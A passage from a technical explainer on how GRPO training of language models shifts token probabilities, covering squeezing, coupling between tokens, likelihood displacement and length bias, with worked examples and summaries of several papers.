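Now suppose the rollouts contain A, A, A and C, and only C is correct. The logit of A falls by 0.75 and that of C rises by 0.75. T is again zero, so the logits of B and D don't change. The softmax total shrinks this time because A was the most probable token, so its term falls by more than C's rises. The probability of B therefore rises to 0.332 and that of D to 0.055, although neither token was sampled.

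| Token | Before | A, A, B, C sampled, one A correct | A, A, A, C sampled, C correct | One failed rollout, D sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.261 | 0.549 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.191 | 0.332 | 0.293 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.095 | 0.351 | 0.134 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.024 |

When T is zero, the probabilities of all unsampled tokens change by the same percentage, so B remains six times as likely as D in the second group. For small steps, the direction of the change depends on the sum of each rollout's advantage times the probability of the token it wrote. This sum, which is +0.14 in the first group and −0.26 in the second, is another covariance, this time between success and the token's probability. Unsampled tokens lose probability when the successful rollouts wrote the more expected tokens, and gain it when they wrote less expected ones.

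### A single failed rollout

The last column of the table shows a context that only one rollout reached. That rollout wrote D and failed, so its advantage is −0.577, the value for a wrong answer in the group of eight with two correct ones. No other rollout contributes to this context, so T is also −0.577. The logit of D falls by 0.577 × 0.95 = 0.548, and the logits of A, B and C rise in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.289, 0.173 and 0.087.

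All three unsampled logits rise, but only A becomes more likely, going from 0.500 to 0.549. B falls to 0.293 and C to 0.134. D's probability falls by 0.026, so almost half of A's 0.049 gain comes from B and C, which had nothing to do with the failure. B and C become less likely because their logits rise too little to offset how much A's larger increase raises the softmax total.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, they prove that the punished token always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens are equally likely at the start, every token except the punished one gains probability. If one token already holds most of the probability, the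 others lose probability too, and that token gains what they lose.

The effect also grows stronger the less likely the punished token was. For a small step, an unsampled token gains only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which equals the sum of all squared probabilities minus the probability of the punished token. In the example the sum is 0.365. Punishing D puts the threshold at 0.315, just above B's probability, so only A gains. Punishing B would put it at 0.065, so A and C would gain and D would lose. Punishing A would put it below zero, so every alternative would gain, with B rising to 0.377, C to 0.173 and D to 0.054.

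### Why rollouts soon stop sharing a context

All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the first token has the same context in each. After that, two rollouts share a context only as long as all their tokens so far are identical. At a choice like the one above, two rollouts get the same token with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. After five such choices, they are still identical in only 0.6 per cent of cases. An answer with thousands of tokens contains many more than five real choices, so most of its text follows a context that no other rollout reached.

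In those contexts the advantages don't balance, because T is the advantage of the one rollout that reached each context. Ren and Sutherland note that, in their setting too, a push up and a push down offset each other when they apply to identical contexts, but squeezing dominates when the contexts differ.

Contexts with a single failed rollout are therefore common, but squeezing is strong only if that rollout also wrote an unlikely token, such as D, which the policy writes only 5 per cent of the time. The pushes also average out if the choice of token makes no difference to the outcome. Half of the failed rollouts through this context would write A and lower its logit by 0.289, and the other half would write something else and raise it by 0.289. For outputs sampled from the current policy, squeezing therefore causes random movement more than steady drift. This movement can still persist, because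 the policy may never return to exactly the same context and receive the opposite push.

Ren and Sutherland's experiments lack this averaging. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Neither answer comes from the model, so the rejected answers tend to be unlikely from the start, and training repeatedly lowers the probability of the same ones. Across models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, preferred answers, rejected answers and rephrasings of both became less likely as DPO continued. The probability went to the tokens that were already most likely at each position. In one run, the average log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

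They also tested the prediction that squeezing weakens when the punished answer is more probable. Before DPO, they fine-tuned one model on both the preferred and the rejected answers to make the rejected ones more probable. Other answers then lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to the baseline's in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude in 60 per cent.

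This is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for the size of its effect in GRPO, which samples its own answers. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO and identifies tokens that training should not penalise even though they appear in wrong answers. A method based on this idea raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

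### Do zero-sum advantages leave unsampled answers alone?

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that GRPO explores poorly because it leaves the logits of unsampled answers unchanged, including those of correct but unlikely answers.

Their derivation has the same form as the equation for several rollouts above, but with whole answers in place of tokens. It treats each possible answer as having its own logit. The logit of an unsampled answer then changes by −ηT times the answer's probability. All rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so T is the sum of the group's advantages, which is zero.

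The algebra is right, but a probability can change even when its logit stays the same. D's logit did not change in either group of four, yet its probability fell in one and rose in the other.

The list of answers is also a simplification, because a language model assigns logits to possible next tokens, not to whole answers. An unsampled answer usually begins like some sampled one. If a rollout succeeds, the opening it shares with an unsampled answer becomes more likely, which can make the unsampled answer more likely too. Where the two answers diverge, the unsampled continuation gains or loses probability as in the examples above.

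Even at the first position, the balance holds only if all rollouts carry equal weight, and GRPO gives shorter rollouts more weight because it divides by length. In the earlier example with short correct answers and long wrong ones, the weighted advantages at the first token sum to +0.0087, so the logits of unsampled first tokens fall slightly. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, these logits would not change.

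Yu and colleagues' claim therefore holds for logits at a context shared by the whole group, when the weights are equal and the policy is still the one that sampled the answers. It does not establish that GRPO leaves the probabilities of unsampled answers unchanged.

### When correct tokens lose probability

Spillover onto unsampled tokens matters most when some of them are correct. In the example with the single failed rollout, suppose A and D are wrong and B and C are correct. Training lowers the probability of D, but the combined probability of B and C also falls, from 0.450 to 0.428, and the lost probability moves to the wrong token A.

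Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, work out when this can happen. They consider a single position at which every token is either correct or incorrect. Sampled tokens get the reward R_c if correct and R_w if incorrect, and unsampled tokens count as zero. Q₊ is the total probability of all correct tokens and Q₋ that of all incorrect ones. With N samples, one small step changes Q₊ by

$$\Delta Q_+=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S)\,Q_-\,a+(S-R_w)\,Q_+\,b+S\,(Q_+u_--Q_-u_+)\Big]$$

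Here a is the sum of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens, and b is the same sum for the sampled incorrect tokens. u₊ and u₋ are the corresponding sums for the unsampled correct and incorrect tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each multiplied by the token's probability.

The term with a is the gain from pushing sampled correct tokens up, and the term with b is the gain from pushing sampled incorrect tokens down. Neither term can be negative. The term with u₊ and u₋ comes from the unsampled tokens and can have either sign. When the sampled tokens are mostly wrong, S is negative and all unsampled logits rise. This helps if the most likely unsampled tokens are correct and hurts if they are incorrect.

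The correct tokens lose 0.0015 in total when the only sample is a failed D with a reward of −1. In this case, S is −0.05, and a is zero because no correct token was sampled. Pushing D down contributes +0.0011, but the unsampled tokens contribute −0.0025 because A is much more likely than B or C.

This loss is much smaller than the 0.022 in the softmax example, mainly because the formula comes from differentiating a token's probability. At the first step after sampling, GRPO in effect differentiates the logarithm of that probability, which removes a factor of 0.05 from the push on D. If we repeat the derivation with the logarithm, the sum of advantages T replaces S in the unsampled term, and that term disappears wherever the whole group shares a context with equal weights. Under GRPO, correct tokens are therefore at risk of being lost in this way mostly in contexts that only some rollouts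 reach.

### More rollouts per prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude from their formula that drawing more samples makes training safer for correct tokens because fewer tokens go unsampled. The chance that N samples all miss a token with probability p is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.05, this is 44 per cent with 16 samples and practically zero with 512. For p = 0.001, it is 98 per cent with 16 samples and still 60 per cent with 512.

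They first checked this in a simulation of a single choice among 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. With few samples per step, some correct tokens lost probability during training. With very many samples (the largest setting was 51,200), every correct token gained probability. The simulation used the same gradient of the probability as the formula, so it tests the reasoning under the formula's assumptions, not how closely GRPO follows them.

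They then continued training two copies of a real 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one with 16 rollouts per prompt and the other with 512. Advantages were calculated relative to the group's average, then normalised over the whole batch. After 134 hours, the copy with 16 rollouts had improved from 61.7 to 62.0 in mathematics and from 52.0 to 52.7 in coding. The copy with 512 reached 62.9 and 53.5 after 123 hours and was still improving at 174 hours. On more than 10,000 test problems, its success rate was 0.33 percentage points higher at equal computing time, a small difference but unlikely to be chance.

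The result supports using more rollouts, but the effect on unsampled tokens may explain little of it. The copy with 512 rollouts also used a quarter as many prompts per step and a higher learning rate. Its larger groups more often contained both correct and wrong answers, so the filter for zero-variance groups kept 62 per cent of its samples, compared with 41 per cent for the other copy. More samples also make the estimate of each group's average less noisy. Liu, Lu and colleagues did not test any group sizes between 16 and 512 on the real model. Far into an answer, a larger group mostly adds new contexts and samples few of the tokens missing from existing ones.

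### Training on wrong answers only

The clearest evidence that outputs can become more likely without direct reward comes from training a model only on its wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, discarded the correct ones and gave each wrong one a score of −1. Any rise in correct answers therefore had to come from making wrong answers less likely. They trained a second model only on correct answers, each scored +1.

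They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a correct answer at all, and it falls if training makes the answers too alike. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the results were:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
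|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced almost all of GRPO's accuracy gain on MATH, without the drop in Pass@256. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points at Pass@256, and the differences there amount to one to three problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar pattern. Training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0, compared with 93.9 for GRPO, while training on correct answers alone did not improve it.

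Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the softmax gradient. Pushing down a wrong token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so the freed probability goes to continuations the model already found plausible. The same gradient can also produce squeezing, depending on how likely the punished token was. Wrong answers that the policy samples itself consist mostly of tokens it found likely, and pushing down a likely token raises the probability of most or all of its competitors. Squeezing dominates when the punished token was unlikely. The explanation assumes that the plausible alternatives are often correct, which is reasonable for a model specialised in mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models.

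The equation does not fully explain why training on correct answers had such different effects from training on wrong ones. Suppose C is the only correct token in the four-token example. On average over the policy's samples, rewarding C with +1 raises its logit by 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Punishing A, B and D with −1 instead has the same average effect on all four logits, because the two schemes differ only by a constant added to every reward, and such a constant never changes the average gradient. The measured difference must come from departures from this idealized calculation, such as having few samples per question, taking several steps per batch, clipping, or averaging over answers of unequal length. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

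Zhu and colleagues also had to switch off advantage normalisation, so their setup is not group-relative. When all eight answers in a group were wrong, training made all eight less likely. With normalisation, that group would have supplied no reward gradient.

Yu and colleagues came closer to GRPO by keeping its advantages but dividing the positive ones by ten. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, the positive advantages then total 0.35 and the negative ones −3.46, so T is −3.12. With a step size of 1, the logit of an unsampled token with a probability of 0.05 rises by 0.16 at a context shared by the whole group. Qwen2.5-Math-7B achieved higher Pass@k with this change than with plain GRPO on all three benchmarks, and the lead grew with k. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten instead made the model's answers more alike, and it did worse than GRPO at large k on two of the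 three benchmarks.

The benefit must arise at individual token positions, where alternative tokens have probabilities large enough for their logits to move noticeably. The theory describes changes to the logits of whole answers, but those would hardly move. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, and its logit would change by roughly that amount.

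Both forms of negative training became unreliable over long runs. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, and Yu and colleagues report that the number of questions the model never solved rose suddenly late in training. They suspect that wrong answers in which the model was already confident displaced correct ones. This can happen because the softmax gradient for lowering one wrong token raises the most likely alternative, whether or not it is correct. Zhu and colleagues prevented the decline in their runs by giving correct answers a weight of one tenth instead of zero. Yu and colleagues used the same ratio with GRPO's advantages and still found training unstable, so a small positive weight is not always enough.

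## Why does an update on one text change the probability of another?

In the four-token examples, each logit could change independently. A real network uses the same weights for every context, so an update that makes "so" more likely in one rollout also changes word probabilities in other rollouts and in answers to other prompts. For small updates, one formula gives the direction and size of all these changes.

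### The coupling formula

Each token k in a training batch has a gradient g_k, with one rate for each weight. Cheng and colleagues write one GRPO update as a step along the average of these gradients, with each gradient multiplied by its rollout's advantage. (They fold the probability ratio and clipping into the advantage.) With N tokens in the batch and step size η, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_k\,g_k$$

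Now take any token j. Each weight's change alters the log-probability of j by the change times j's rate for that weight. Adding this up over all weights gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_j\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k}\langle g_k,g_j\rangle\,A_k$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a network with only two weights, the rates might be (2, −1) for token j and (1, 1) for token k. The inner product is then 2 − 1 = 1, so a step that raises k also raises j. If the rates for k were (−1, 1), the inner product would be −2 − 1 = −3, and raising k would lower j.

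Separating the token's own term from the others gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_j\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\langle g_j,g_j\rangle\,A_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\langle g_k,g_j\rangle\,A_k\Big)$$

The first term in the large bracket is the token's own contribution, which always has the same sign as its advantage. The sum after it, called the coupling term, combines the effects of all other tokens in the batch and can have either sign.

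The formula also applies to a token outside the batch, such as a word in the answer to a different prompt. That token has no contribution of its own, so its probability changes only through coupling.

### Which tokens affect each other

Inner products over billions of weights are expensive to compute and hard to interpret, so Cheng and colleagues look only at the output layer. The earlier layers turn the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and the output layer multiplies this list by a matrix to get the logits. For the weights in that matrix, the inner product splits into two factors:

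$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\approx\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,\langle r_j,r_k\rangle$$

The first factor measures how similarly the network represents the two contexts. In the second, r is the prediction error, which has the entry 1 − π for the token that the policy wrote and −π for every other token. These are the rates from the softmax gradient in the previous section. If o_j and o_k are the tokens written at the two positions, the second factor is

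$$\langle r_j,r_k\rangle=\mathbb{1}[o_j=o_k]-\pi_j(o_k)-\pi_k(o_j)+\sum_v\pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v)$$

The first term is 1 if both positions contain the same token and 0 otherwise. For identical tokens, the expression equals (1 − π_j)(1 − π_k) plus a small sum over the other tokens, which Cheng and colleagues leave out. That sum is never negative, so leaving it out doesn't affect their conclusion. The product (1 − π_j)(1 − π_k) is 0.49 if the token had a probability of 0.3 in both positions, 0.007 if it had 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other, and 0.0001 if it had 0.99 in both. An update on one "therefore" can strongly affect another if the policy was unsure about both, while two commas that were almost certain to come next have practically no effect on each other.

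For different tokens, the expression is usually small because neither position gives much probability to the other's token. It can still matter if the two contexts are similar. If both positions have the probabilities from the previous section (0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05), the expression is −0.185 for A and D and +0.165 for C and D. The positive value means that penalizing D also lowers the probability of C, which is the squeezing effect again.

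Cheng and colleagues computed both factors for pairs of sampled tokens. The inner product of the hidden states was positive for most pairs and higher when the tokens were identical. The second factor was close to zero for most pairs, so strong coupling was rare and occurred mainly between identical tokens when the policy's predictions of both were uncertain.

### Nearly half of the tokens move the wrong way

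Coupling can outweigh a token's own advantage. In the group with two correct answers (+1.732 each) and six wrong ones (−0.577 each), "therefore" might appear in both correct answers and three of the wrong ones, with probability 0.3 each time. If the inner product of a hidden state with itself is 1 and that between hidden states from different answers is 0.8, the token's own contribution in one of the wrong answers is −0.577 × 0.49 = −0.28. The two correct answers add 2 × 1.732 × 0.8 × 0.49 = +1.36, and the other two wrong ones add −0.45. The total is +0.62, so "therefore" becomes more likely in that wrong answer despite its negative advantage.

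An update can also make a word less likely in a correct answer. If "therefore" appears in one correct answer and all six wrong ones, the correct answer contributes +0.85 to the word's update there, but the wrong answers contribute −1.36, for a net of −0.51.

Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. To measure how common it is, they trained three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each of 128 questions, and compared every token's log-probability before and after a GRPO step. For nearly half of the tokens, the log-probability moved against the sign of the rollout's advantage. Correct and wrong rollouts had very similar shares of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were similar in size. Most of the flipping disappeared when they removed the wrong rollouts from the update, so the flipping must come largely from interactions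 between correct and wrong rollouts.

The count includes any change in log-probability above one millionth, so the probabilities of some flipped tokens barely changed. Even so, the sign of a rollout's advantage poorly predicts whether the probability of an individual token in it will rise or fall.

### Removing a token's partners from the update

Cheng and colleagues tested the formula more directly by running each update twice, once in full and once without a chosen set of tokens. They compared the two runs to see whether the removed tokens had been raising the probability of a candidate token. They call the share of candidates that the removed tokens boosted the boost rate.

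Removing random tokens gave a boost rate of 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. Removing tokens that were both identical to the candidate and uncertain under the policy gave 75 per cent. Sets that met only one of these conditions gave 66 and 43 per cent. The results were almost the same whether the update changed all weights or only the output layer.

This supports the prediction about which pairs interact, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly they interact in practice. In the formula, a partner from a wrong rollout lowers the candidate's probability, so the boost rate also depends on the mix of advantages among the removed tokens. Cheng and colleagues don't report that mix. They also used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas training normally uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the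 sign of each weight's gradient, which would have hidden the differences between tokens.

The effect of updating only the output layer is only a partial guide to the effect of updating the whole network. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two, about 70 per cent of token probabilities moved in the same direction under both, against about 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Does cancellation find the useful tokens?

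By the covariance rule, any push that correct and wrong answers share cancels out. Cheng and colleagues propose that this gives GRPO a hidden form of credit assignment, in which the tokens whose pushes don't cancel are the ones that helped.

To test this, they applied two updates to the same model, using the same rollouts. One was ordinary GRPO, and the other set the advantages of all wrong rollouts to zero. They then sorted the tokens by part of speech and added up how much each type had gained in probability. When the wrong rollouts had zero advantage, symbols, determiners and other template words received most of the increase. Under ordinary GRPO, the increase shifted to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

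They also estimated how much individual tokens contributed to success. For each token, they sampled 256 continuations that began just after it and 256 that began just before it, where the policy could choose a different token. They defined the token's value as the difference in success rate, corrected for how often the policy would have chosen the same token anyway. Tokens that gained probability had a higher average value than tokens that lost it, in both correct and wrong rollouts. This gap was small, and Cheng and colleagues plot it in thousandths of the success rate. It grew with more rollouts per question, and it shrank or reversed when almost all or almost none of the answers were correct. GRPO therefore separates useful tokens from useless ones on average, but makes many errors in any single update.

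If cancellation helps, training code should keep the opposing rollouts in the same step. Many training frameworks split a batch at random into smaller mini-batches, each with its own gradient step, which can separate the correct answers to a question from the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues tried two changes. One keeps all rollouts for a question in the same mini-batch. The other collects rollouts until correct and wrong ones are both well represented and discards the surplus. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

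| Model | Standard GRPO | Questions kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

(For the 7B model with balanced rewards, Cheng and colleagues print an average of 42.4, but their six scores average 40.5.)

The largest gain, 7.2 points, was for a model whose standard run collapsed during training, so much of the gain comes from avoiding the collapse. The 4B model gained 1.7 points. Keeping questions together lowered the score in five of six comparisons on the AIME contests but helped on the other benchmarks. Balancing the rewards also changes which rollouts the model learns from, which could help for reasons unrelated to cancellation. Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by doing the reverse. They put correct and wrong rollouts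 into separate mini-batches, and performance dropped substantially.

All these experiments used mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Cheng and colleagues leave other domains and graded rewards to future work.

### When penalising wrong answers holds back correct ones

Cancellation can be harmful when a wrong answer is mostly right. Its correct steps get the same penalty as its mistake, and because an update on one text also changes the probability of similar texts, the penalty pushes down the probability of the same steps in correct answers.

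Researchers first described this problem in preference training. Razin and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) could lower the probability of the preferred answers along with the rejected ones. They called this likelihood displacement and suggested discarding the training examples that cause it.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for the same effect in GRPO. They sampled eight answers per question from three small models and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, applied a single GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. On many questions it barely rose, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell on a significant share of questions. They named this lazy likelihood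 displacement, a term that covers both a fall and a rise below some small threshold.

Setting the negative advantages to zero usually made the probability of the correct answers rise much more, and many of the weakest gains became several times larger. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct answers to some questions gained more when the update included the wrong ones.

The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right. On a question about how many primes below 30 are odd, the wrong rollout listed the primes correctly but dropped 29 in a later step and answered eight instead of nine. On a problem about combination locks, a rollout reached the correct answer, 770, several times but scored zero because it kept rechecking the answer until it hit the length limit.

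Deng and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens, using two sums that extend the coupling formula to whole answers. The first sum pairs each token of a correct answer with each token of the wrong answers, multiplies the similarity of their hidden states by the similarity of their prediction errors, and weights the products by the size of the wrong answers' advantage. The second does the same with the tokens of the correct answers, weighted by their advantage. The larger the first sum minus the second, the less the correct answer gains.

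The proof treats each context's hidden state as a free parameter, but in a real network shared layers compute all of them. It also assumes that all answers to a question start with different tokens, but both answers in the example about primes start with "To determine". The score still has some predictive power. Deng and colleagues ranked 57 contest questions by it, and five of the top ten were also among the ten whose correct answers gained least. A random ranking would match about two. With another model and 47 questions, six of the top ten matched.

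### Sparing the correct steps in a wrong answer

The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), calculates how strongly each token in a wrong answer is coupled to the tokens of the correct answers. If this value exceeds a threshold, training multiplies the token's penalty by 2|0.5 − p|, where p is the share of correct answers. With two correct answers out of eight, the factor is 0.5, and the penalty shrinks from −0.577 to −0.289. With four out of eight, the factor is 0, and the penalty disappears. In the example about primes, the tokens above the threshold included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps.

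In single updates with the penalty on these tokens removed entirely, correct answers gained more than under GRPO on every question. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped much less. The effect on accuracy was modest:

| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1 | 41.9 |
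| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9 | 36.3 |

These are averages over five benchmarks, two of which have only 30 and 40 problems. The 3B model's gain comes entirely from solving one more problem on the 30-problem benchmark and five more on the 40-problem one. Its combined score on the three larger benchmarks fell. Results also depend on how much of the penalty remains. With p itself as the factor, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 40.6, below plain GRPO.

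Wrong answers are still useful for training. The same model averaged only 39.8 when it trained on correct answers alone, and 40.0 when the reduced penalty applied to every token in the wrong answers.

### Token Hidden Reward and alternative answers

A smaller gain for the sampled correct answers isn't always harmful, because it leaves probability for other answers that may also be correct. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, follows up this idea by extending the score to tokens in correct answers and giving it a sign. A token's hidden reward is positive if its update makes the group's correct answers more likely and negative if it makes them less likely. Tokens of either sign occur in both correct and wrong answers.

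Most tokens have a hidden reward close to zero. When Deng and colleagues trained only on the tokens with large values, accuracy was about the same as with GRPO on all tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 34.8 with both methods, and the 7B version scored 43.3 with the selected tokens and 42.7 with all of them. The selected tokens overlap by around 90 per cent with the tokens the policy was most uncertain about. The formula predicts this overlap, because a token the policy was sure of has a tiny prediction error and so hardly affects any other token.

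They then gave tokens of one sign slightly more weight and those of the other sign slightly less. For the 7B model, the results were:

| Weighting | Accuracy, most likely token at each step | Accuracy, random sampling | At least one of 256 samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7 | 28.6 | 79.2 |
| More weight on positive tokens | 46.8 | 26.6 | 76.9 |
| More weight on negative tokens | 44.0 | 29.7 | 80.0 |

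The first column averages six benchmarks, and the other two cover only the three hardest. Deng and colleagues conclude that emphasising positive tokens strengthens the answers the policy already favours, while emphasising negative ones preserves alternatives. The first and last columns fit this reading, but the middle one doesn't fit as well, because a policy that concentrates on its correct answers should also produce them more often under random sampling. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two weightings gave almost the same accuracy in the first column, 36.3 and 36.4.

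### Search agents

Displacement can do more damage when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models to answer factual questions by writing search queries and reading the retrieved text. Only the final answer earned reward, and the update excluded the retrieved text because the model hadn't written it.

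At first, rewards rose while the log-probability of correct rollouts stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, the log-probability fell slowly while rewards kept rising. This is possible because the model can answer a question correctly in many wordings, and each one can become less likely while their total probability grows. After step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients became very large and training collapsed. Deng and colleagues applied the one-update test to questions from the training set and found that, in this last phase, correct answers lost probability on more than half of them.

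They trace the severity to both factors in the coupling formula. The contexts are similar because a rollout can begin with a good search and still end in a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong rollouts began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout's query, so training was penalising good queries. The prediction errors are large because the retrieved text is unlike anything the model would write, and the model assigns lower probabilities to the words that follow such text.

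The process can then reinforce itself. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in two places, the product (1 − π_j)(1 − π_k) rises from 0.01 to 0.16, so the same penalty has sixteen times the effect. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so longer or more frequent searching can't explain it.

The remedy, LLDS, penalises a fall in the log-probability of a query or answer, and applies the penalty only to the tokens responsible. On seven question-answering benchmarks, it improved average scores over plain GRPO by 45 per cent for a 3B model and 37 per cent for a 7B model. These gains are large partly because the plain GRPO runs are prone to collapse. The result supports the view that falling likelihood drives the collapse, but the penalty also limits how far the policy drifts in general, which could stabilise training for other reasons. Earlier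 studies attributed the collapse to other causes, such as small numerical differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them.

### How far does this explain changes on distant prompts?

For a token in the answer to an unrelated prompt, let mᵢ be the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all token gradients in rollout i. If all tokens carry equal weight, the group changes the distant token's log-probability in proportion to

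$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i m_i=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i(m_i-\bar m)$$

The covariance rule also applies here, with overlap in place of the presence of a phrase. If the distant token overlaps equally with all eight rollouts, the group has no net effect on it. If the overlap is instead 6 with each of the two correct answers and 5 with each of the six wrong ones, the sum of the overlaps weighted by advantage is 20.78 − 17.32 = 3.46. Without the wrong answers, it would be 20.78, six times as much. Group-relative training therefore cancels the part of the effect on distant prompts that comes from overlap common to all the rollouts, just as it cancels the effect on incidental phrases that all the rollouts contain.

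The experiments don't test this prediction. Cheng and colleagues measured tokens in the batch they had just trained on, and both displacement studies measured correct answers to the question just used for the update. A one-step calculation could also, for several reasons, miss what happens over a whole run.

Very small effects can add up if they keep the same direction over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps raises a distant token's log-probability by 0.0005, the total is 0.5, and the token becomes 65 per cent more likely. If the direction is random at each step, the typical total is only 0.016, a change of less than 2 per cent. It is impossible to tell from a single step whether the direction will persist.

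Ren found evidence of such accumulation in DPO. One rejected answer has a weak effect on an unrelated response, but a dataset contains thousands of rejected answers. In his experiment, responses unlike any of the training answers lost probability much faster under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The effect should be weaker in GRPO, because it penalises answers that the policy itself sampled.

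Opposing pushes can also leave a lasting change even when they cancel in a one-step calculation. Ren trained a simple model to predict each of 16 tokens from the one before it, using random sequences that had no pattern to learn. Raising the probability of some sequences made the model's predictions flatter. When he also lowered the probability of an equal number of other random sequences, the predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. In GRPO, opposing pushes likewise rarely share a context.

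The formula also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam rescales each weight's step and carries over part of the earlier gradients, so the change in a distant token's probability at one step also depends on previous batches.

The output-layer version predicts changes in single words. On a distant prompt, it predicts a change where the policy has a moderate chance of writing a word whose probability training has just changed, such as "wait", and where the network represents the context much like the one in training. A tendency to refuse or to answer briefly can show up in many different words and may be determined in earlier layers, which the output-layer approximation leaves out. The full formula covers such a tendency, but none of these studies computed it for one.

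## Which training settings move text that the reward says nothing about?

The coupling formula multiplies each token's gradient by an advantage. Before that product reaches the weights, training code may divide it by the length of the answer or by the spread of the group's scores, drop it at the clipping limit, and pass the total to an optimiser that mixes in gradients from earlier steps. None of these operations depends on what an answer contains, but each affects which text gains probability. Two developers can therefore use the same prompts and scorer and end up with models that write differently.

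### Dividing by the length of the answer

With GRPO's division by length, and without a KL penalty, the update at the first step after sampling is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)$$

Averaging the loss over an answer's tokens gives the same update as summing it with the advantage Aᵢ replaced by Aᵢ/Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the answer's length in tokens. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.577, the result is −0.00577 at 100 tokens and −0.000577 at 1,000, so training penalizes longer wrong answers less. It also reinforces shorter correct answers more, since an advantage of +1.732 becomes +0.01732 at 100 tokens but only +0.001732 at 1,000. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias.

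The two preferences cancel on average when correct and wrong answers to a question have the same mix of lengths, because the advantages sum to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the bias as minor within a single GRPO step. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, which clips whole answers at once and so drops far more tokens from the update. The offset also fails when the text so far already determines the outcome. After an early mistake, almost every continuation ends in a wrong answer, so little offsets the preference for length.

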